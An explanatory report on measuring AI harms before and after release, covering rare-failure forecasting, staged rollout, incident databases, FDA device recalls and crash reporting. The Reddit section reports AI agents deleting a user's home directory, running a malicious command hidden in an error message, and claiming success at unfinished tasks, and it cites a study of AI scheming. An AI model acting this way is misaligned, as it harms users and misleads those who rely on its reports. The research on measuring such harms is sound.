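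A prediction can also make itself false, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction*. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be empty, drivers may fill it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also counts deliberate attacks on a model as performative, which makes the idea relevant to fake content. Sellers of fake reviews will change how they write once a detector starts to catch their reviews, so the detector's score on last year's fakes is a poor guide to how well it will catch next year's.

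The problem is smaller for systems whose predictions nobody can influence. Software that looks for broken wrists does not change whether a wrist is broken, although it may change which patients a doctor sends for an X-ray.

### Harms that need time or scale

Testing a chatbot in short conversations with 10,000 people does not show what happens to someone who talks to it every night for six months. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that tests that rate the content of replies cannot detect slow harms such as dependence, even in principle. It suggests measuring how long people take to end a session, how often they return and whether the chatbot is replacing human company. It also criticizes developers for testing with a typical adult in mind, because adolescents and older people may find it harder to stop. The paper relies on argument and individual incidents, and does not measure how often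 dependence occurs.

A longer trial could detect some slow harms before release. Suppose 2% of people who don't use a developer's chatbot become dependent on some kind of technology within six months, and the developer wants to know whether using the chatbot raises this to 3%. By the same formula as before, the trial would need about 3,800 people who use the chatbot and 3,800 who do not. Drug companies run trials of that size, but a chatbot version might be replaced before its trial ended. The participants would also have to use the chatbot as freely as they would at home.

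Harms that depend on the number of users are harder to reproduce in tests. The legal scholar Noam Kolt recounts how Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT soon after the chatbot's release in 2022. The answers looked reliable but were often wrong, and people could produce too many for the site to check one by one. A test before release could have measured how often ChatGPT's answers were wrong, but it could hardly have predicted when they would overwhelm the forum's volunteers.

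Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues more generally that a complex system can cause harm even if none of its parts is defective. If that is right, testing each part separately will miss some harms, however large the tests are.

### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

Researchers have found ways to learn more about rare failures from the same number of tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, instead of recording whether one answer was bad. Most of the risk usually comes from a few questions, and the probabilities for the worst questions tend to grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases. The researchers therefore fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a doubly logarithmic scale, and extend it to larger numbers of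 questions.

Suppose the worst question in 100 produces a bad answer 0.1% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so asking ten times as many questions divided the logarithm by 1.5. If the pattern continues, the worst question in 10,000 will produce a bad answer about 5% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13% of the time. A developer could therefore see that a release is dangerous even if no question in its test looked alarming.

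The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. In a wider set of these experiments, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They made forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. The forecasts help with rare failures, but the researchers did not test them under distribution shift, because they always drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source.

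Angell and colleagues use a different technique called importance sampling. They alter a model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its harmful answers, and give each one less weight if the original model was less likely to write it. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. The estimated rate for the original model is then 50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. In their experiments, this gave about the same results as ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The technique requires access to the model's internal parameters, and they tested it only on single questions, not longer conversations.

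Reichherzer and colleagues go further. They partly reverse a model's safety training until failures become common, then calculate back to the trained model's failure rate. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly. With about 1,000 labeled answers, they could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. The method requires the model from both before and after safety training, so an outside tester can use it only on open models or with the developer's help. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method for models whose inner workings are hidden. Its experiments on ten open models and two leading ones concerned answers that use excessive computing power.

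These estimates can still be badly wrong for the rarest failures. Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studied small models and probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods estimated exactly zero because they never found an input that triggered the failure, while others tended to overestimate. The paper suggests that a cautious safety audit might prefer overestimates. Even a rate of one in a billion can matter, because more than a billion people may one day run AI agents continuously (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026).

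All of these methods need someone to specify which failure to look for and supply the questions. A developer could have used them to measure how often its chatbot gives instructions for making a poison, but not to discover that users would come to depend on the chatbot.

### Simulation and staged release

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone. The alternatives in their report include simulators, staged scenarios and pilot studies, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. A simulator can cover 275 million miles without endangering anyone and repeat a dangerous scene with thousands of small variations. Developers can also use simulation to test other systems, for example by having one AI model play a chatbot's users or by inventing job applicants from groups that are rare in the real data.

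Simulation makes large tests cheap, but the rule of three then bounds the failure rate only in the simulated world. If the designers of a driving simulator had never included a person lying under the car, a billion simulated miles would not have revealed the fault in Cruise's software. A company also needs data on real crashes to learn how well simulated crashes match them. Simulation is therefore most useful for testing rare combinations of things that designers already know about.

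In a staged release, a provider first offers its system to a small share of users, watches for problems and then expands. If 1% of those 100 million daily conversations go to the new version, one day provides a million real conversations. If none of them fails, the rule of three implies at most about 300 failures a day at full scale, compared with 30,000 after the original test of 10,000 conversations. Ten days without a failure would lower the limit to about 30 a day.

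The calculation works only if someone would notice the failures and the first users resemble the later ones. People who volunteer for new software may be younger or more skilled, so it is better to choose the 1% at random. Random selection also helps with performative predictions. A bank that tries a new model on randomly chosen borrowers can compare their defaults with everyone else's to see the model's effect.

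A staged release is less effective against slow harms, unless the first stage lasts for months, and does very little against harms that come from widespread use. For example, a trial of a résumé screener at one employer won't show what happens when every employer uses it.

The first users also take a risk on behalf of later users. Even a small public release puts the product on the market, so releasing it in stages limits how many people a hidden fault can harm but does not reveal the fault beforehand. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) ask whether small risks soon after introduction might be worth accepting if they help cars become safer sooner. The answer depends partly on who bears the early risk, since pedestrians are exposed to it without having agreed to be.

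### When to regulate

If testing leaves gaps, regulators have to decide which rules to apply before release and which afterwards. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) draws on economics to group rules by when they apply. Rules before training limit what a developer may build, for example by forbidding a lender to use an applicant's sex. Rules between training and deployment apply to the finished model, which a regulator might stress-test. Rules after deployment apply to results, such as a gap in loan approvals between two groups.

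They think rules for the finished model are the most promising. A regulator can run a model on any number of cases before the model affects anyone, but it cannot inspect in advance how a loan officer will use her judgment. Rules set before training are rigid because nobody knows yet what the model will be like. Rules based on results can punish a lender for bad luck, since defaults also depend on the economy and on who applies.

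They also distinguish between the stage a rule applies to and when a regulator checks it. A regulator could require every lender to test its model for bias before deployment, but examine those tests only at lenders whose decisions later show a large gap between groups. This saves money and lets the regulator focus on cases where something may have gone wrong, but some people have already been harmed by then.

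Their formal model assumes that the lender and the regulator both know how the training data relate statistically to later conditions. With that knowledge, inspecting the finished model reveals a great deal. Nobody has that knowledge at the start when predictions are performative or a chatbot's uses are still changing, which strengthens the case for rules about results.

Waiting for results creates its own problem, which scholars of technology call the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change. Paz makes a similar argument about AI, warning that measures that would have worked early may fail once companies, markets and institutions have arranged themselves around a system.

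The dilemma applies to AI software even though a provider can replace a model overnight, because the habits and institutions around the model change more slowly. A benefits agency that has dismissed its claims officers cannot return to human decisions by switching off the software. A person who has come to rely on a chatbot for company may suffer if the provider withdraws it.

The agency could keep some of its officers for the first year and have them decide a random sample of claims. It would pay for two systems at once, but it could compare their decisions and would still have people who knew how to do the work. If the officers decided only 1% of the 100,000 claims, though, they would see about five widows with a foreign pension, too few for the agency to learn much about that group.

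## Public reports of AI incidents

The first sign that a deployed AI system has harmed someone is often a news story or a post by the person affected. Several organizations collect these reports in searchable public databases, but the databases include only incidents that someone noticed, attributed to AI and made public.

### Two databases

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a US nonprofit. Editors review the submissions and add cases they find themselves. They give each event one number and attach all the reports about it, so twenty articles about one crash count as a single incident. The database also accepts near misses. Its incident numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026.

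The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, relies mostly on software to collect and classify news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and other news. An incident has led to harm, such as an injury, damage to property or a violation of rights, while a hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate.

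The monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Part of the difference comes from counting hazards, which made up six of the nine entries dated December 2. One of the six was Elon Musk's warning that AI could lead to human extinction. The same event can also appear twice, because the software stops adding articles to an event after four days and is likely to treat later coverage as a new event.

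*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) pooled 9,705 entries from these two databases and a third, the AIAAIC repository, to study what happens after an incident. Its data include the responses that news articles mentioned, such as lawsuits, bans and denials, but do not show whether companies did what they had announced.

### Shares of the four harms

Neither organization counts its entries by the four harms, but two sets of figures allow a rough comparison. The AI Incident Database has published an automatic classification of 988 incidents, based on the risk categories of Slattery and colleagues. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) uses themes to group the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026.

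| Harm | 988 classified incidents | 148 incidents added May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety hazard | 261 (26%) under system safety, failures and limitations, which also covers failures that injure nobody | About 29 (20%): 18 with robotaxis, robots and other physical systems, 11 with chatbots |
| Subgroup discrimination | 115 (12%) under unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | No separate count |
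| Speech restriction | No category of its own | No separate count |
| Inauthentic content | 193 (20%) under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, plus some of the 84 (9%) under disinformation, surveillance and influence | About 76 (51%): 27 scams, 25 political campaigns, 12 cases of sexual images, 12 of other fakes and privacy violations |

Fakes make up about half of the recent entries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which uses language models to classify incidents in the same database, likewise attributes around half of them to systems that generate video, voices or images. A reporter can easily find and describe a fake video of a politician, but discrimination usually becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions, and a single wrongly deleted post rarely makes the news. News outlets did report that an automated moderation system at the messaging service Discord had banned more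 than 8,000 users over harmless images, and the database counts all of those bans as one incident.

The editors' choices also affect the shares. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed AI-generated fakes around an election there and searched back through the local press. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Experts disagree about how to classify AI incidents. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of the harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act. The best language model matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classifications tested, but only after the researchers had rewritten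 its instructions using the same ten incidents.

### Why more reports may not mean more harm

A count of incidents mixes three things, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*: how much people use AI, how often its use leads to harm, and how often someone reports the harm. As a formula,

reports = use × harm rate × share of harms reported

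Suppose use of a chatbot doubles in a year, the harm rate halves, and the share of harms reported rises from 2% to 6%. Reports will triple, although the number of people harmed hasn't changed.

Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that AI incident reports rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Changes in the share of harms that get reported may have contributed to this rise, but that share can move in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper offers only a suspicion that growing underreporting is the stronger effect.

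Reporting is also uneven across companies and victims. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on news coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found no account by a child, since every case came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. It adds that slow harms such as dependence rarely produce a single event to report.

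A single entry in the AI Incident Database can represent one person or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six described individuals, three described safety tests, and three described wider patterns, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Together, the 12 entries represented an estimated 10,000 to 110,000 cases. The number of cases may therefore have grown by far more or far less than the sixfold increase in entries.

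Readers can also mistake a collection of reports for a measurement. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model." *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Guardian covered the post four days later under a headline that ended in "study finds."

### A test of companies' monitoring

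Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to investigate whether companies monitor their systems after release. They started with 1,365 records and kept 1,123 that dated from 2020 to 2026 and were relevant to the governance of deployed systems. Removing deliberate misuse and pure misinformation left 568. Two more rounds of review removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases, leaving 480 incidents.

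A program then searched the news reports and the database's own fields for evidence that companies had met nine requirements from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary NIST framework. For example, it counted words such as "recall" or "shutdown" as evidence that a company had withdrawn its system.

Companies' internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456. In 77.1% of incidents, the program found no evidence of the post-market monitoring that the AI Act requires. Companies recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of incidents, mostly after the harm had occurred. Of the 24 incidents that companies detected themselves, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with the monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal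 monitoring may do more than any other single measure to improve accountability.

The 5% figure is a poor measure of the share of problems that companies catch, because problems caught internally rarely become public. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 problems, of which companies catch 800 and outsiders find 200. If 1% of the first group and 75% of the second become public, a database will contain 8 problems that companies caught and 150 that outsiders found. Companies will seem to have caught about 5% of the problems when they caught 80%. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which means readers cannot use their data to tell careful companies from careless ones.

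The 77.1% figure has a different weakness. A reporter covering a wrongful arrest has little reason to describe the software company's monitoring plan, so an article that doesn't mention a plan is poor evidence that none existed. The study counts these 77.1% as non-compliant even though it has a separate category for insufficient evidence. The AI Act's monitoring duty also applies only to high-risk systems, and it had not taken effect when the incidents happened. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies only 26% of the incidents in the whole database as high-risk.

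The comparison between 87.5% and 5.3% is partly circular. The program looked for signs of monitoring in keywords and in how people discovered the incident. An incident that a company's own monitoring caught was therefore likely to score well, whatever else the company did.

The study also excluded misuse, misinformation, scams and impersonation, which removed most inauthentic content, so its findings do not extend to that harm. It does provide good evidence that outsiders bring most publicly known incidents to light, so a regulator that relied only on companies could miss many of them.

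### Accounts of harm on Reddit

Many harms are too small or too private to be reported in the press. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for them on Reddit. The researchers, who worked at Google, used a language model to search 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for those about harm from AI, including distress about what AI might do. The model selected 575,000, about one in ten. It then summarized each selected post, created 12 categories and 47 subcategories, and assigned the posts to them.

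The researchers checked a sample at each step. Of 50 posts the model had selected, 35 were about AI harm, which suggests that about 170,000 of the 575,000 were not. Of 50 posts it had rejected, one was about AI harm. The paper reports that the model caught 97% of relevant posts, but this treats selected and rejected posts as equally common, when the model rejected about nine times as many as it selected. If 2% of all rejected posts were relevant, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts and caught only about 80%. That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single error.

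The later steps were more accurate. In 93% of the sampled summaries, the harm described was in the post, and 89% of the category labels were correct. The two human reviewers initially agreed on the labels for only 72% of posts, so some of the errors may be matters of opinion.

Ordinary frustration was the largest category, at 45% of posts, followed by AI hallucinations and other inaccuracies at 16% and psychological distress at 14%. A post could belong to several categories. The categories also include over-censorship and wrongful account bans, neither of which has its own category in the AI Incident Database's classification. People probably notice these harms easily because they lose a post or an account.

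Rowe and colleagues examined three trends in more detail. Posts about AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, as companies released agents that could operate a user's computer. One agent deleted a user's entire home directory while the user was away. Another ran a malicious command hidden in an error message, which let an attacker into the computer. Some agents reported success at tasks they had not completed, so their users had no immediate reason to suspect a problem.

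Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI made up a steadily growing share of posts. Many came from workers whose managers had ordered them to use AI without giving them time or support. The workers then had to correct its output, which could take longer than doing the job themselves.

About 8,500 posts, or 1.5%, expressed grief over a chatbot companion that a company had withdrawn or changed. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew the older GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. The effects appeared in the data within days. None of the expert lists of AI harms that the researchers reviewed had a direct equivalent for this kind of harm.

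The researchers' choice of sources may exaggerate the gradual trends. They picked the 1,000 Reddit communities with the highest shares of AI-harm posts in May and June 2026, then collected those communities' posts going back to January 2025. A community that had complained about AI in early 2025 but had since moved on would not have qualified, so the sample overrepresents complaints that were growing. This bias is much less likely to explain sudden peaks that coincide with a product change.

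Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and nobody verified their stories. Reports on other social media have similar gaps. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched X for signs of AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals, notes that professional developers may be unable to share what they see at work, and less technical users may not recognize such behavior.

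### Surveys of experienced harm

A survey of randomly chosen people has a denominator, the number of people asked, which databases and social media lack. In November 2024, the research organization NatCen surveyed UK adults for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It used a probability-based panel, which people could not join simply by volunteering, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* The sample included 3,513 people, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025).

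Two-thirds of survey respondents said they had experienced AI-generated harms such as false information, financial fraud and deepfakes, according to *What does the public really think about AI?* (2025), an article by ITI, a professional body for translators. Sampling error would rarely shift this result by more than about two percentage points.

It is harder to know what the two-thirds experienced. People might answer yes whether they recognized a deepfake at once or lost their savings to one. People can also blame AI for a scam that a human wrote, or fail to notice a convincing fake.

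A survey of this size also can't measure rare harms. If chatbots had seriously injured one in 10,000 UK adults, that would be more than 5,000 people, but the sample would probably include none of them.

### From a report to an investigation

Public reports are most useful for revealing a new kind of harm, and some sources do so quickly. The OECD's software processes news one to four days after an event, but Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for the AI Incident Database's 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles. A single credible account can justify an investigation. The deleted home directory was a reason to examine what agents can do without permission, even if such deletions are rare.

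Mengesha and colleagues suggest that investigators who want to know how common a harm is first specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count and over what period. Investigators can then estimate the growth in harm and the growth in use separately. If harm has grown faster than use, the harm rate has gone up. Underreporting does not distort this comparison as long as the share of harms reported stays the same, but a change in that share does. If the plausible estimates differ by more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate.

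Better estimates of this kind still depend on someone noticing the harm. Each of the widows with foreign pensions saw only her own rejection letter, so she would have no reason to submit a report about AI. If a survey asked whether AI had ever harmed her, she might well say no.

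## Safety hazards in recalls, injury reports and crash reports

US law requires the makers of medical devices and automated cars to report certain injuries and failures, whereas public databases depend on people choosing to report harms. Regulators therefore learn of some events that no journalist would cover. However, most of this information comes from the companies that make the products, and the reports rarely include data on how much people use them.

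### Injury reports on medical devices

The FDA publishes reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The standard deadline is 30 days, or five if the problem calls for urgent action to protect the public. Importers and facilities such as hospitals must also report some events.

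Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on a set of 823 AI devices. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of them and a home blood glucose meter for 275, together 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four product types with the most reports in their table account for only 82%.

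A product with many reports is not necessarily dangerous. The glucose meter may have had more users than the other devices, or a manufacturer that was more conscientious about reporting problems. Many of its reports described user mistakes, such as inserting an expired test strip. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

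The categories can also be misleading. Only two of the 943 reports recorded a death. Both deaths were of people who used the glucose meter, and the text of each report indicated that the meter had not caused the death. Another report recorded an injury after a heart analysis was wrongly negative, but the manufacturer traced the error to one of its human analysts. Details that might settle such questions are often missing. The date of the event was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%.

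Some faults will not appear in any single report. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 have it. A healthy patient has no grounds for complaint, because the program allowed for a 20% chance that she was healthy. The fault becomes obvious only when someone checks all 100 patients and finds that 70 are healthy instead of the expected 20. Doctors may also stop using an unhelpful program without telling anyone, since being unhelpful does not normally count as a reportable malfunction.

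### The sinus surgery reports

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, reports that the FDA had received eight reports about the device in roughly its first three years, including one of an injury. After the change the FDA received at least 100, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of those injuries allegedly occurred because the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

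Two patients who had strokes after damage to an artery have sued, claiming that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which bought TruDi in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. This increase is a strong reason to investigate, but it has several possible explanations. Surgeons may have used the system in many more operations after 2021, and the lawsuits may have prompted people to report problems they would previously have ignored. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations that ended in strokes, so the software is not the only factor the two cases share.

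The FDA reports do not provide the number of operations performed with each version of the software. They also lack a record of where the system showed the instrument to be, which an investigator could compare with scans showing where the injury occurred. If injuries per operation had jumped with the new version, and the displayed positions had been wrong, the case against the software would be much stronger.

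Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The true share of AI failures could be lower, because ordinary software also has bugs, or higher, because a nurse may be unable to tell that an algorithm caused a wrong reading. Sixteen reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the 16 episodes and concluded that its device had missed only one, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each.

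### A method from drug safety

Specialists in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale, have long worked with reports that lack a denominator. They often don't know how many people take a drug, so they examine what share of its reports concern a particular problem, and compare that with the share for other drugs. The result is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Applied to medical devices, the formula is

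PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the device to the problem, and b is the number of other reports about the device. c and d are the corresponding numbers for all other devices.

Suppose the FDA has 200 reports on a program that reads chest scans, and 30 of them (15%) mention a missed finding. Among 10,000 reports on all other devices, 500 (5%) mention one. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 15% divided by 5%, or 3. A common rule of thumb treats a PRR of at least 2 as a signal if there are at least three reports of the problem and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how poorly chance explains the difference, is at least 4. Here the statistic is about 40 and the 95% confidence interval for the PRR is 2.1 to 4.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

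Still, the ratio does not prove that the program misses more than it should. It compares the program with all other devices, including ones like infusion pumps that don't read scans and so can't miss a finding. If missed findings also make up 15% of the reports on competing scan readers, the ratio against those competitors is 1.

The ratio also depends on how often the device fails in other ways. Of the 170 other reports on the program, 100 might concern a crash at startup. If the manufacturer had fixed that bug before release, 30 of the remaining 100 reports would mention a missed finding, and the PRR would double to 6, even though the program missed the same number of findings. Conversely, a device that fails unusually often in every respect can have an ordinary ratio for each problem.

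Publicity can also distort the ratio, since a news story about missed tumors prompts doctors to report more of them. One event can also produce several reports. Investigators therefore need to remove duplicates, read the individual accounts and, where possible, rerun the program on those scans before drawing conclusions.

The method is also hard to apply to AI devices. In the data of Babic and colleagues, comparing one AI device with all the others would mostly mean comparing it with a microbe identifier and a glucose meter. Many other devices have too few reports to give a meaningful ratio.

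### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is usually better evidence of a defect than an injury report, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. A recalled product may stay in use, since the FDA's definition of a recall includes corrections as well as removals. For software, a correction may be an update. Manufacturers start nearly all recalls themselves, although the FDA can order one if a company refuses to act on a danger to health.

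Three studies of AI medical device recalls reached quite different totals. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) found 162. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found 43.

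| Study | AI devices | What the researchers counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 182 pairings of a recall number with a device, covering 60 devices | Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | 162 recalls | Manufacturers attributed 42% of recalls to software design |
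| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 devices, each counted once | Devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the hazard of a recall (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

Most of the gap arises because the two teams counted different things. If a company recalls one device three times, Lee and colleagues count three events and Ren and colleagues count one device. Lee and colleagues also found more recalled devices, 60 compared with 43. They had a slightly longer list of devices and searched the recall records in November 2024, while Ren and colleagues' data ended in August. The rest of the difference may come from how each team matched recall records to devices.

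Both teams found that recalls tend to come early. Ren and colleagues report a median of 458 days between authorization and recall. Lee and colleagues found that 43.4% of recall events occurred within a year of clearance, about double the figure they cite for all devices with 510(k) clearance, the route that relies on similarity to an existing product. These figures could overstate the tendency because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared last year cannot yet have had a recall in its fifth year.

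A survival analysis, which takes into account how long each device has been on the market, reduces this problem. Using this method, Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of devices have their first recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. Slightly more first recalls therefore happen in the first year than in the next two combined. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had been recalled, a lower share than for other 510(k) devices, though this may be partly because many AI products are new.

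### Missing studies and recalls

If devices that were not validated in clinical studies fail more often, regulators have a reason to demand more evidence before clearance. Lee and colleagues found support for this idea. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without validation as for validated ones, after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Odds are the number of devices with a recall divided by the number without one, so if 3% of validated devices had a recall, about 8% of devices without validation would.

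Lee and colleagues did not adjust for sales, which could matter a great deal because a fault is more likely to be found in a device used in 1,000 hospitals than in one used in two. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch products quickly may contribute, but higher sales are at least as plausible an explanation.

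Ren and colleagues present their result as further support, but it is weaker than their summary suggests. They used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions, and estimated a hazard ratio of 1.39. This means that, at any given time, devices with missing information had a 39% higher rate of recall than devices with a reported study. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true ratio under the model, runs from 0.84 to 3.52. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 16% lower rate of recall to one about 3.5 times as high.

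The researchers nevertheless report an association because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. In a simple analysis with neutral prior assumptions, a characteristic with no effect would pass this test in one direction or the other about 40% of the time. Their model pulled weak effects toward zero, which should reduce false alarms, but it considered more than 30 candidate characteristics, and 43 recalls are very few for distinguishing among so many possible causes.

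It is also odd that the effect appeared in the model for the missing-information group but not for the 218 devices reported to have had no clinical study. If a lack of testing led to recalls, those devices should show the effect at least as clearly.

In the raw figures, manufacturers recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with missing information. Much of that threefold difference may have other causes. For example, products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. The agreement between the two teams is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they studied largely the same devices and recalls. The association is plausible, but neither study shows that requiring a clinical study would have prevented the recalls.

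The causes of recalls are uncertain too. Ren and colleagues found that 12 of 43 recalled devices had a report or safety notice about a problem with how people used the device. They state that such problems were the most common trigger for recalls, but a reported problem need not have been the reason for the recall. In the records Chen and colleagues examined, manufacturers attributed only two of 162 AI device recalls to errors in use and 68 (42%) to software design. Software design accounted for only 7% of recalls among 510(k) devices generally. But the software design category includes ordinary programming errors as well as faults in a trained model, and manufacturers were still investigating 23% of the AI recalls.

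Regulators cannot rely on injury reports alone to predict recalls. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found neither a MAUDE report nor a safety notice from any of 18 European countries. Some reports may exist under a slightly different product name. In other cases, the manufacturer may have found the fault before anyone reported an injury, which is how monitoring should work.

### The US crash reporting order

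Car companies have reported crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Before that, they sent the agency quarterly figures that did not identify automated vehicles, and they had to include a death only if someone had alleged a defect.

The current version of NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has been in force since June 16, 2025, and covers both self-driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, where a person must supervise the car. The companies it names must report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to the hospital, set off an airbag, or involved the car hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving systems, they must also report crashes after which a vehicle needed towing. These reports are due within five days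 of the company learning of the crash. Companies report some less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly, such as those likely to cause more than $1,000 in damage.

Under the 30-second window, a company cannot exclude a crash on the grounds that its system switched itself off just before impact. The window also covers crashes that the driver caused after taking over, so a reported crash is not necessarily the system's fault.

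The previous version of the order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that this forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although the agency's follow-up often began several days later. It adds that most companies contact it directly after a notable crash. The agency estimates that the order now takes companies 19,208 hours of work a year, down from 31,319.

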